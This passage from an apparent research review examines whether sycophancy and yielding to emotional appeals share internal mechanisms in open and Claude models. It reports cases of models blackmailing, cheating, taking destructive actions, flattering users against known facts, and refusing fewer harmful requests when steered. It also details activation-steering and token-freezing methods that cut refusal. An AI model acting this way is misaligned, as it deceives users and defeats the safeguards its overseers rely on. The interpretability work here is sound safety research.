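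So steering towards "calm" makes Claude more sycophantic but less likely to blackmail or cheat. This provides a way to test whether giving in to emotional appeals is more like sycophancy or more like blackmail and cheating. If a model gives in for the same reason that it flatters, "calm" should make it give in more often. If it gives in because the user's urgency leads it to cut corners, "calm" should make it give in less often.

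A user's desperation may not simply carry over to the model. The "desperate" vector did become active while Claude read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and again as Claude decided on blackmail. But in the eight messages described earlier, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's text was almost unrelated to their activity just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11), partly because the team chose messages where the two should differ. When one speaker's emotions were intense, the vectors for the other speaker also tended to shift towards calmer ones. A panicked plea might therefore make "calm" more active in the reply, and "calm" is one of the vectors that increased sycophancy.

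### A possible pathway from distress to giving in

Together, these findings suggest a pathway that could connect the two failings. In this pathway, a user's distress makes a caring representation more active, which softens the model's judgment and leads it to grant a request it would otherwise refuse. The evidence is much better for some of these links than for others.

| Link | Evidence from the emotion-vector experiments | What is missing |
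|---|---|---|
| Distress activates a caring representation | The "loving" vector rises before sympathetic replies, but also before replies to people who aren't distressed | The same message with and without the distress |
| The caring representation softens judgment | Steering towards positive emotions increases sycophancy in Claude, Qwen and Gemma | Cancelling the natural rise in "loving" to see whether the criticism returns |
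| Softened judgment leads to harmful help | None | Harmful requests with and without an emotional appeal, while researchers steer the "loving" vector |

Claude's behaviour in real conversations fits the first two links. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationship questions probably involve more distress than most, but they also give the model only one side of a dispute, which could also explain the higher rate. The rate was highest, at 38%, in conversations about spirituality, where distress is a less obvious explanation.

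The second link also depends on whether steering reproduces what normally happens. Adding the "loving" vector can make Claude flatter people even if something else causes its everyday flattery. Steering can also be much stronger than anything that occurs naturally. In a separate experiment on Claude's preferences, the team added vectors at half the usual size of the activations. In the tests that varied a number, such as the Tylenol dose, the natural component along an emotion vector was at most about 8% of the activations' size, judging by the range that Hong (2026) gives in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*.

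Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises the related objection that the vectors may mainly track kinds of situation that people happen to describe in emotional language. On this view, "desperate" stands for having few options left, and steering with it works because it roughly approximates the pattern that drives the behaviour. By the same reasoning, "loving" might stand for a conversation in which people usually offer comfort. Claude would then validate a sad user because it is continuing a familiar kind of conversation, with no separate step in which care makes it less critical. Peiris proposes analysing the same episodes with emotion vectors and another way of reading the activations, to see which changes first.

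The experiment by Miao and colleagues on distressed users shows how to test whether a naturally occurring shift in activations affects behavior. They first subtracted only as much as the distress had added to the activations, then tried a stronger correction. The first subtraction reduced refusals of harmless requests by 4.2 percentage points in Qwen3 8B and 0.5 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which is good evidence that the natural shift contributes to the refusals, at least in Qwen. But the pathway predicts that distress would make the models refuse less.

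The last link, that softened judgment leads to harmful help, is a conjecture. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude in tests of its preferences, blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy. None of these tests measured whether pleading, blame or affection from a user makes Claude more likely to grant a harmful request.

Their experiment on preferences comes closest. Claude chose between pairs of activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The team converted the choices into ratings like those used for chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If this applies to harmful activities too, a positive emotion could make Claude less averse to them. But choosing between two descriptions is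 very different from carrying out a harmful request, and the team attached the emotion to the activity, not the user.

Hong repeated this experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and the results suggest the opposite. Steering towards a positive emotion such as gratitude made helpful activities more attractive to Llama but unsafe ones less attractive. The average changes were only a few points, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that a positive emotion need not make a model more permissive. However, Peiris reports that in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions during tasks, while negative ones reduced them. Anthropic interprets this to mean that negative emotions make the model stop and think. If so, a caring representation might weaken refusals by making Claude less wary, even if Claude had no particular wish to please the user.

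A harmful request can also activate other emotion vectors. When a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, poorer customers who spent heavily, the "angry" vector was active throughout Claude's reasoning as it recognised the harm. If the user had also pleaded, the "loving" vector might have become more active, and the outcome could have depended on which vector had more influence. Claude's care might even have strengthened its refusal if it extended to the customers.

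## One emotional axis that moves both refusal and sycophancy

The Claude experiments tested emotion vectors on sycophancy but not on refusal of harmful requests. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* and found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests and agree more often with users' opinions. This is the strongest internal evidence that the two failings share a cause, but that cause may just be a preference for certain opening words.

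The direction comes from a common psychological model that places each emotion on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Anger and excitement are both high in arousal but have opposite valence. Sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal.

### Fitting the two axes

The team started with 211,225 text samples that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They kept the texts with a single label and recorded the model's activations at the end of each one. For each emotion, they computed a vector at every layer:

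vector(emotion) = average activation over texts with that emotion − average activation over neutral texts

Sun and colleagues' vectors include whatever all emotional text has in common, which the Claude researchers removed from theirs by subtracting the average across all emotions.

The team then asked the model to rate each of the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, from −1 to 1. Llama rated excitement 0.87 for valence and 0.93 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60. To find the arousal axis, the team centred the emotion vectors on their average, found the main patterns of variation among them, and used regression to choose the mix of patterns that best predicted the arousal ratings. With only two patterns, for example, the best mix might be 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, which is itself a direction in the activations. The regression penalised large weights, which makes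 it less likely to fit quirks of so few emotions. The team found the valence axis in the same way and then set the two axes at right angles.

The emotions' positions on the axes closely matched Llama's own ratings, with correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The arousal correlations were slightly lower in Qwen3 8B (0.79) and Qwen3 14B (0.81). But high correlations are easy to get when fitting 27 points. A harder test used 44,728 English words rated by people. Llama's valence axis predicted those ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 at the best layer, but the arousal axis reached only 0.23. The team point out that a single word reveals little about arousal without context.

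Steering also changed the tone of Llama's writing. Raising arousal increased an automatic arousal score by up to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but lowering arousal reduced the score by only 0.16. So arousal is less well established than the other axis, especially at its calm end, even though its effects on behaviour are more consistent.

### Effects on refusal and agreement

Sun and colleagues measured refusal on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They measured sycophancy on three sets of multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion, counting how often the model chose the matching answer. The table shows Llama's results on HarmBench and the political questions.

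| Arousal steering | Harmful requests refused | Answers matching the user's political opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered (−0.30) | 93.5% | 61% |
| None | 86.5% | 78% |
| Raised (+0.30) | 59.5% | 84% |

Both results are what a shared tendency to yield would predict. Random directions changed refusal by at most two or three percentage points and hardly affected agreement.

When the team steered arousal to the extreme setting of +0.45, refusal fell to about 5%. This figure is much less informative than it looks, because 29% to 71% of replies were abnormal at that strength, and garbled replies don't count as refusals. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% of replies were abnormal, but the effects were small. Llama refused 82.5% of the requests at +0.10 and 91.5% at −0.20.

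The results for sycophancy are weaker than those for refusal. On questions about language processing research, lowering arousal reduced agreement from 97% to 84%. On philosophical questions, agreement stayed between 65% and 71% with steering, compared with 69% without it. If steering confuses the model, it may guess more often, which would lower an agreement rate that starts near 100%. The increases are therefore better evidence than the decreases, but they were only six points on politics and two on philosophy. These questions also have no agreed right answer, so agreement may reflect the model's own view rather than deference to the user.

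The Qwen models needed about seven times as much steering for comparable effects. At the highest setting, refusal fell from 89.5% to 67.0% in both models. Fewer than 1% of replies were abnormal at that setting in Qwen3 14B, compared with 17% in Qwen3 8B, so the 14B result is the paper's cleanest for refusal. The paper says the effects replicate in Qwen, but its Qwen figures cover only refusal, so the evidence that steering affects both refusal and sycophancy comes from Llama.

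Valence had larger effects on some tests, but its effects were less consistent. Steering Llama towards unpleasantness reduced agreement on political questions from 78% to 47%. It also raised refusal from 8% to 55% on XSTest, which the team used to test harmless requests that sound risky. But steering towards either pleasantness or unpleasantness reduced agreement on the questions about language research.

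### The first words of a reply

Sun and colleagues explain these effects through the words that begin a reply. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each candidate's score determines how likely it is to come next. Llama began 83.4% of its refusals with "I", mostly as part of "I can't", but only 4.6% of its compliant replies. Compliant replies more often began with words such as "Here" or "Yes". The team identified 21 words that were common in one kind of reply and rare or absent in the other.

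On this account, called lexical mediation, moving the model's activations along an emotional axis changes the scores of refusal and compliance words. Each word has its own direction, and its score rises when the activations move that way. Refusal words point slightly towards unpleasantness and low arousal, while compliance words point slightly towards pleasantness. Raising arousal therefore makes "I can't" less likely relative to "Here".

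The opening words shifted as the account predicts. Without steering, refusal words had 89.6% of the probability for the first word of Llama's replies to harmful requests. Raising arousal by 0.30 cut this to 65.4%, close to the 59.5% of requests that the model refused at that setting. The average log-odds of a refusal word over a compliance word (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) fell by 5.63, which is equivalent to dividing the odds by about 280. Most replies still began with a refusal word because the odds had favored refusal so heavily before steering.

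A small push on the first words of a reply could plausibly decide the rest. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that safety training shapes the first few words of a response much more than later ones.

To test whether the 21 words matter, the team recorded their scores at the start of a reply and froze them for the rest of it. Without any steering, this cut refusal from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. The team concluded that refusal depends on the model updating the scores of these words as it writes.

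But freezing could also break the replies, because it keeps "I" as likely in the middle of a sentence as at the beginning, where it is usually Llama's most likely word. The random words are a poor control for this, because most of them presumably had low scores at the start and would rarely appear where they don't belong.

The test also doesn't show that steering works only through these words. When the team lowered arousal by 0.10, refusal was 90.0% without freezing and 44.0% with it, which they describe as a collapse of the steering effect. Yet the steered model refused 18 points more often than the unsteered one when the words were frozen, and only 3.5 points more often when they weren't. The frozen scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word, which would fit their account, but the result is equally compatible with steering also working through a second route,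 which they don't rule out.

On average, refusal and compliance words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. If these differences fully explained refusal, valence should control it more reliably than arousal does, but the experiments found the reverse. Switching off the 500 neurons that most strongly promote refusal words also reduced refusal by only about 5%. Opening words probably explain part of refusal, but not all of it.

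### A shared disposition or a shared final step?

Suppose the tutor withholds the quiz answers because of its instructions, and corrects the student's claim about the seasons because it has learned the right explanation. These could be separate processes that both tend to produce replies beginning with "I can't" or "No". Making those openings less likely would then cause both failures, even if the tutor's response to guilt or disagreement hadn't changed. In that case the failures would share only a final step, whereas a shared disposition would be something earlier in the process that responds to pressure from the student and leads to both.

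Several findings support the final step as an explanation for the refusal results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse, with a cosine of only 0.16 between the two directions. If Llama is similar, raising arousal could make it comply with requests it still represents as harmful. Asking the steered model to rate how harmful the requests are would test this.

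Refusal can also fall for reasons unrelated to emotion or a wish to please. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering models towards answering in JSON, a data format used by software, made every model it tested refuse fewer harmful requests. A JSON reply usually begins with a bracket, which leaves less room to open with "I can't", so the result fits the idea that much of refusal depends on how the reply begins.

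Sun and colleagues also steered Llama along the usual refusal direction, which they found by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests. This direction is nearly perpendicular to both emotional axes. Steering against it cut refusal on HarmBench to 2.0%, and steering either with or against it reduced agreement with users' political opinions. So Llama can lose almost all of its refusals without becoming more sycophantic, at least on this test.

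The opening words explain the sycophancy results less well. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to pick one of the listed options, so it is unclear why making "Here" more likely than "I can't" would lead it to pick the user's answer. The team ran the freezing test only on refusal.

*The Geometry of Yes* provides some evidence that emotion affects sycophancy before the model chooses its words. In Qwen 2.5 32B, steering towards positive emotions increased sycophancy when applied in the middle layers but had no effect in the late ones. If emotion only made agreeable words more likely, late steering should have worked too. The post suggests that late steering leaves too little computation for the change to spread. However, its experiment used a different model and positive emotions instead of arousal.

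A general readiness to comply could also connect the two results, and Sun and colleagues describe the effect of arousal as an increase in compliance. But when they raised arousal, Llama's score on a standard test of following ordinary instructions fell from 62.7% to 60.9% at +0.20. This counts only slightly against a general readiness to comply, because the test depends on ability as well as willingness.

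The larger gap is that none of the harmful requests included an emotional appeal, so the study measured only direct refusal. The results would support a shared disposition only if raising arousal also increased the effect of emotional appeals.

### Emotional text that increases refusal

Sun and colleagues did test some emotional text, and it had the opposite effect from a successful appeal. They put 15 short negative statements before the requests in their refusal tests. Most described a misfortune as the model's own, such as a missing sister or a fire at the family home. Every statement shifted Llama's activations towards unpleasantness and low arousal, and the one with the largest shift increased refusal by 30%. Some tests used harmless requests, so part of that increase could be needless caution.

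These statements fit the results for users who mention their own distress, although they are not appeals, because nobody asks for sympathy or blames the model. When Miao and colleagues added a mention of the user's distress to a request, the log-odds that the reply would start with a refusal word rose by 0.73 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 3.23 in Qwen3 8B. Qwen also had a much larger increase in unanswered harmless requests.

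Those messages expressed agitated distress, with racing thoughts and anxiety. On Llama's axes, the agitation should have reduced refusal and the unpleasantness could have increased it, so the unpleasantness may have had the stronger effect. Or the user's agitation may not carry over to the reply. In Claude, intense emotion in one speaker tended to go with calmer emotion representations for the other. If Llama works the same way, a panicked plea would lower the arousal of the reply and make a refusal more likely.

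The results for single emotions make it even harder to predict what a real appeal would do. The team steered Llama with the vectors for anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy and sadness, one at a time. At a strength of 0.10, all six increased refusal of harmful requests from 86.5% to at least 90.5%. This included excitement, which has the highest arousal rating of all 27 emotions, even though high arousal is supposed to reduce refusal.

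The likely reason is the subtraction. Each single vector contains everything that distinguishes emotional text from neutral text, and something in the part they share may make Llama refuse. Centring the vectors before fitting the two axes removed that part, but a real user's emotional message would include it. So even a plea that raised arousal could make the model refuse more often overall.

Subtracting single emotion vectors at a strength of 0.30 also reduced sycophancy, lowering Llama's agreement with users' political opinions from 78% to between 57% and 74%. The paper's text lists disgust as the most effective, at 67%, but its figures show larger drops for two other emotions. If adding the vectors has the opposite effect, emotion in general makes Llama both agree more and refuse more, as it did when users were distressed. But the study doesn't report agreement rates when the vectors were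 added, and the drops could partly come from confusion.

### Why calm has opposite effects in Llama and Claude

Lowering arousal made Llama less sycophantic, but steering Claude towards "calm" made it more sycophantic. These results would contradict each other if arousal controlled sycophancy in both models.

One explanation is that calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal. The three vectors that increased sycophancy in Claude were "happy", "loving" and "calm", which differ in arousal but are all pleasant. The increases in *The Geometry of Yes* also came from pleasant emotions, and emotions differed mainly in valence in both of its models. However, it didn't test "calm" separately. The result for political questions in Llama also fits, since unpleasantness reduced agreement there more than low arousal did, but the result for questions about language research doesn't.

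The low end of Llama's arousal axis may also not represent calm. The 27 emotions didn't include calm or contentment. Llama rated only sadness and disappointment below zero for arousal, and relief, the closest emotion to calm, got exactly zero. Setting the axes at right angles removes some of the unpleasantness from the low end, but it can't add the missing examples of contentment. Steering towards this end may therefore make Llama flat or listless, which would be quite different from making Claude serene.

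The tests also differed. Claude wrote open-ended replies to people with unlikely beliefs, so a soothing manner could easily turn into validation. Llama chose between fixed answers, which left little room for soothing.

These differences probably explain the conflict, but they also weaken the case for a single emotional axis behind both failings. Adding a true "calm" vector to Llama would test this, because calm is pleasant but low in arousal. If pleasantness drives sycophancy while arousal mainly drives refusal, a calmer Llama should flatter users more and also refuse more harmful requests, whereas a single tendency to yield would make it refuse fewer.

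## Sycophancy inside the model, compared with refusal

Raising arousal in Llama weakened refusal and increased agreement, but the two effects might have only the opening words of a reply in common. A more direct test is to find the parts of a model that produce each behaviour and check whether they are the same. Researchers have traced refusal and several kinds of sycophancy through open models but have rarely compared the two. Sycophancy also seems to have several parts, so giving in to an emotional appeal could share a cause with only one of them.

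### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for three directions: one for agreeing with a user's false claim, one for agreeing with a true claim, and one for praising the user. The two kinds of agreement are harder to separate because the replies can look identical.

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine fell to about 0.07. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in general first and distinguish true from false agreement later. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

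Steering confirmed that the directions have different effects. In Qwen3 30B, steering towards false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the other two behaviours each changed by about 1 point at most. The effects were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering towards praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

The praise direction may represent compliments in general, because the team added praise to the example replies without distinguishing deserved from undeserved praise. They also left out emotional validation, the form of sycophancy closest to yielding to an emotional appeal. So their results show that agreement and praise can be separated, but not whether comforting a distressed user belongs with either.

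### Three possible motives for agreeing

*Gotta Catch them all* divides agreement by whether it appears to come from warmth, approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. The experiment put Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations where someone pressed it to agree. In one, a manager wanted it to approve a misleading way of reporting quarterly results. The system prompt told the model to play someone who values harmony, someone who uses charm to get ahead, someone who fears a backlash, or a balanced person who speaks honestly. The researchers subtracted the model's activations in the balanced role from its activations in each of the other roles, which removed whatever came from the situation itself.

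The three agreeable characters wrote similar replies. A language model that saw only the text picked the right character from five options, including a blunt one added as a control, 57.8% of the time. It identified the conflict avoider in only 18.7% of cases, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. But a simple classifier using Gemma's activations distinguished the three agreeable characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

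That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model had read different instructions for each character. The researchers therefore wrote 80 more scenarios without assigned characters, and a new classifier separated the three motives with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the warmth scenarios involved a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, and the conflict avoidance scenarios involved a hostile one, so the classifier may have recognised the kind of scene rather than the motive.

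A better test is to train a classifier on the assigned characters and then apply it to the new scenarios. After a correction for the overall difference between the two sets, the classifier reached 81.7% accuracy at layer 22, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Being told to fear conflict and facing a hostile person therefore have something in common in the activations. It could be a motive for agreeing, or only the idea of a threat.

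The paper's results indicate that the three motives largely share attention circuitry, although its abstract describes that circuitry as distinct. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information from one place in the text to another. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two motives, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. All three motives also shared one dominant direction, which accounted for about 40% of the variation in how the activations differed from the balanced character's.

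These results look more like one tendency with three variants than three separate mechanisms. An emotional appeal might act on what the variants share, and then it wouldn't matter much whether the appeal worked through warmth or fear of conflict. But what they share might only be the model's representation of playing a compliant person.

The researchers also argue that Gemma avoids conflict by default rather than mainly seeking approval. The balanced character's activations were closest to the conflict avoider's in 84.7% of situations, although its replies read most like the approval-seeker's. Such a default would help explain why hiding the reply from the user made so little difference to factual sycophancy in the experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. The activation result is weak evidence, though, because the conflict avoider's instructions describe a cautious person and the balanced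 character's describe a thoughtful one, and similar instructions could produce similar activations.

### Flattery, blame and doubt

The situations in *Gotta Catch them all* used eight kinds of pressure. Flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophancy, with the approval-seeking character scoring up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moral reframing, which presents agreement as the decent thing to do, produced the least for all three characters. Emotional manipulation was also used, but the paper doesn't describe it as especially strong or weak.

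Guilt appeals resemble moral reframing. In one situation, a teammate calls a student selfish and disloyal for objecting to a method she considers unethical. If guilt works the same way as moral reframing, it should be ineffective at making a model agree. Guilt appeals were also associated with fewer donations in the conversations about charity.

However, a guilt appeal also expresses hurt, which is closer to emotional manipulation. Every situation in the paper contained some pressure, so the results show only that moral reframing was a weaker pressure than the others, although the paper describes it as suppressing sycophancy. Even the lowest average score for an agreeable character was about 0.79, compared with about 0.35 for the balanced character. Moral language could also work differently in a harmful request, where it might draw the model's attention to the harm or serve as a justification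 for helping.

The result for flattery is more informative. Flattery was the strongest trigger of sycophancy in Gemma, but praise was one of the least effective ways to get harmful help from the newer models in the Wharton experiments. This suggests that sycophancy and harmful compliance don't have the same triggers. The comparison is rough, since Gemma was playing characters and the Wharton models were answering as assistants.

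Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, compared emotional pressure with plain doubt on trivia questions. After a model had answered correctly, the user either asked whether it was sure or said that the answer was upsetting and that they had been sure of a different one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B switched to a wrong answer 49.7% of the time after plain doubt and 37.7% after the emotional message. Llama 3.2 1B switched more often after the emotional message (52.4%) than after plain doubt (37.8%). Both differences were statistically significant.

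Part of the contrast arises because Llama sometimes withdrew its answer without choosing another, which it did twice as often after plain doubt as after emotional pressure. Counting these withdrawals as giving in narrows Llama's gap from about 15 points to 7. The two models still responded differently to the same messages, so emotional pressure may increase sycophancy in one model but not in another.

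Aamir and Bin Adil also searched for a direction that would predict whether a model was about to give way. In a small pilot with Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to find it but only 0.53 on new questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The same procedure could tell perfectly whether the user had pushed back, so it could find a direction when there was a clear one. Larger models may have a usable direction for giving way, but the pilot shows how easily a small set of examples can produce one that fits those examples and does little better than guessing on new questions.

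Different kinds of pressure may also act through different heads. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) recorded the output of heads in Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions correctly without pressure. They then substituted the recorded output of one head at a time into runs where the model had yielded. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, that head had helped cause the error.

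When the user proposed a wrong answer, the most important early attention heads carried that answer forward before the model had retrieved its own. Eight of the top ten heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, but only four were the same when the user just expressed doubt. An emotional appeal with no factual content resembles doubt more than a stated belief, so it may have little in common with the sycophancy that most factual tests measure.

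### Refusal and sycophancy in the same model

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied how much refusal and sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 7B each depend on a single number. For each behaviour, they started from a known direction and measured the model's coordinate along it, which is how far the activations extend in that direction. If the activations were (3, 2) and the direction were (1, 0), the coordinate would be 3. Changing it to 1 would give (1, 2), leaving the rest of the activations unchanged.

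For refusal, they identified the 3,000 connections between the model's components that contributed most to the refusal coordinate at layer 15. Disrupting these connections cut refusals of 64 harmful requests from 93.8% to 20.3%. They also measured the log-odds of a refusal at the end of the prompt, which fell from 4.943 to −9.734. They then restored the refusal coordinate while leaving the connections disrupted, and the log-odds rose to 4.099:

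share recovered = (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

For sycophancy, they gave the model pairs of instructions, one sycophantic and one not, and measured how far the sycophantic instruction shifted the model's preference towards a stored sycophantic answer and away from a normal one. Replacing the layer 20 sycophancy coordinate in the sycophantic run with its value from the non-sycophantic run removed 29.7% of the shift. Replacing everything at that layer except the coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%.

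| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| What first changed the behaviour | Disrupting 3,000 selected connections | Changing the instruction |
| What the researchers then did | Restored one coordinate | Replaced one coordinate |
| What they measured | Log-odds of refusing | Preference between two stored answers |
| Share of the change undone | 94.2% | 29.7% |

The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't show that refusal depends on one number and sycophancy on many. The researchers chose the 3,000 connections because they build the refusal coordinate, so it isn't surprising that restoring the coordinate repaired most of the damage. A sycophantic instruction can change the model in many ways at once, which leaves far more for a single coordinate to account for. The closest equivalent test for refusal would be to exchange the coordinate between a harmful request and a similar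 harmless one, which might give a figure well below 94.2%.

A somewhat fairer comparison is how many connections are needed to rebuild each coordinate after a disruption. For refusal, 699 of about 261,000 were enough. The sycophancy coordinate measured while the model reads the prompt took 16,451, and for the one measured while it writes, even 14,656 did not meet the researchers' standard. This suggests that refusal is more compact, but the researchers disrupted the coordinates in different ways and warn against comparing the counts directly.

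Neither result shows whether the two behaviours overlap. A compact refusal circuit could lie entirely inside a broad sycophancy circuit or entirely outside it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu didn't compare the two directions or the two sets of connections, and they didn't test whether changing one coordinate affected the other behaviour. Their sycophancy test is also limited here because the model's instructions call for flattery. A model that flatters for that reason is being obedient and might not flatter a user spontaneously.

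### Do the directions overlap?

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Across six open models, sycophancy directions tended to point partly against the refusal direction, and steering along them generally increased compliance with harmful requests. Steering along a direction for self-awareness also increased compliance, though self-awareness has no obvious connection with pleasing anyone. Removing the part of each direction that lay along the refusal direction reduced the average effect on safety by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. This average covers all the traits tested, so the figure for sycophancy alone could differ.

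Sycophancy may affect refusal more than refusal affects sycophancy. When Sun, Yan and colleagues steered Llama against its refusal direction, it stopped refusing almost entirely but didn't agree with users more. Sycophancy directions may therefore include a general readiness to comply, which weakens refusal, while refusal can also fail for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. The two would then partially overlap without any special sensitivity to emotional appeals.

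*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* shows how a direction labelled "sycophancy" can capture something broader than sycophancy. The study tested Llama 3 8B on both sides of each topic, with the user saying in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees both times is going along with the user, while one that agrees only once may have a stable view. For some topics one side was a plain fact, such as that the Earth is round, so the test also shows how steering affects justified agreement.

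The steering direction was the average activation for disagreement minus the average for agreement. Steering reduced agreement by 89% on the topics where Llama had agreed with both sides, compared with 14% on facts with a similarly high starting rate of agreement and 20% across all the plain facts. So the method reduced sycophancy far more than justified agreement, but it also made the model less likely to confirm true statements.

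This happened even though Llama represented the two kinds of agreement differently. At the layer used for steering, their activations varied along mostly different directions, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. This is compatible with the cleaner separation that Vennemeyer and colleagues achieved, because they contrasted false agreement with examples that included true agreement. Their direction could therefore leave out what the two have in common, which contrasting agreement with disagreement does not remove.

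The results also depended on the prompt. Llama agreed with both sides of the sycophantic topics 93% of the time when told to act as a friend in a casual conversation, but only 5% of the time under a neutral prompt. Friendliness may not fully explain the gap, since the friendly prompt also asked for a genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis. The 30-point fall in agreement with plain facts came under the neutral prompt. At the same steering strength, agreement fell only 3 points under the friendly prompt.

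A direction that pushes a model towards "no" in general could also make it refuse more requests. The paper suggests that its direction might activate refusal mechanisms but doesn't test this.

### Does the model know better when it yields?

In both failings, a model may be acting against information it has. A sycophantic tutor may internally represent the student's explanation of summer as false but confirm it anyway. A tutor that gives in to guilt may internally represent the quiz answers as forbidden but still hand them over. If so, both failings arise after the model has made its judgment, and they could have the same cause.

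The main evidence on sycophancy comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026). The paper ranked the attention heads of twelve open models by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and again by how much it differed between users' right and wrong opinions. The two rankings used different questions, yet in a typical model two thirds of the top heads were the same. In Gemma 2 2B, silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging plain statements only changed from 69% to 70%.

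The shared heads therefore help Gemma resist a user's false claim, but it can judge facts about as well without them. Pandey concludes that sycophantic models detect the user's error and agree anyway. However, the rankings average over all the prompts with a wrong opinion, including those where the model didn't agree. Gemma normally resisted in 72% of cases, so the signal could come mostly from those. To support Pandey's conclusion, an experiment would have to find the signal in the cases where the model agrees.

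Chen and colleagues did restrict their analysis to such cases, and their results depend on the kind of pressure. When the user had proposed a wrong answer, the heads that retrieve the model's answer strongly represented the user's answer. This looks more like interference with retrieval than like overriding a known answer. When the user had only expressed doubt, several heads still represented the correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This fits Pandey's account better, but the model had just written the correct answer in the same conversation, so the heads may only have been reading it from there.

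Sycophantic models probably often have the right answer available, but it is less certain that they are representing it when they yield. Pandey's account also doesn't extend easily to contested opinions, where agreement involved many of the same heads but a nearly perpendicular direction. When there is no correct answer, the model has no error to detect, so the finding provides little evidence about flattery or comfort.

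For refusal, the comparable evidence is that GPT-OSS represents harmfulness and refusal separately, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu cite earlier work that found a similar separation. But none of this shows that the model still represents a request as harmful when an emotional appeal succeeds. The appeal might instead have made the request look less harmful, in which case the model would not be complying with something it still represented as harmful.

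Sycophancy and refusal show a similar pattern, but no shared mechanism has yet been demonstrated. In both, the model's judgment about the content seems to be partly separate from what it does with that judgment. The same separation appears when there is no user to please, since many of the heads Pandey identified were also important when a prompt simply told the model to lie. Any model that can write something other than what it represents as true must have some such separation, whatever makes it do so. A shared mechanism would require a single component that overrides both the judgment that a claim is false and the judgment that a request is harmful.

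Researchers could test whether the model resists false claims and emotional appeals through the same mechanism by silencing Pandey's heads and then giving it harmful requests, with and without a guilt appeal, while tracking its representation of harm. If the mechanism is shared, compliance should rise mainly when the appeal is present, and the representation of harm should stay the same. If compliance rises just as much without the appeal, the heads support refusal in general. If only sycophancy rises, the model resists false claims and emotional appeals in different ways.

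## Reducing sycophancy and testing refusal again, with and without pressure

One way to test whether sycophancy and giving in to emotional appeals have the same source is to make a model less sycophantic and see whether it also becomes harder to talk into giving harmful help. This is more practical and direct than comparing the parts of the model that produce sycophancy and refusal. Wang and colleagues ran this test on three Qwen3.5 models with about 2, 9 and 35 billion weights. They trained each model on sycophantic replies, used a technique to limit how much sycophancy it learned, and then sent every version the same harmful requests with and without an emotional appeal.

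Limiting sycophancy hardly changed how often the models refused plain requests, but changed it a lot when the requests came with an appeal. Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to showing that a fix for sycophancy also makes models less likely to give in to appeals. Whether it does show this depends on what else the technique changed and whether the training examples already included harmful requests.

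### Finding a sycophancy feature

The technique needs a direction that represents sycophancy. The team took one from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes a model's activations as a mix of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activations and ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing. The Qwen team, which built the dictionaries for these models, gives an example in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). When a model slipped into Chinese while answering in English, one Chinese-language feature was highly active, and suppressing it kept the reply in English.

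The dictionary for the 2B model has 32,768 features, so Wang and colleagues needed a way to pick one. They had another language model write 1,750 requests for each Qwen model, split equally among seven kinds of situation. In six of them, the user has a bad plan, wants support for an unfounded accusation, assumes something false, reasons badly, describes their own questionable conduct or expresses a biased judgment. In the seventh, the user makes a harmful request.

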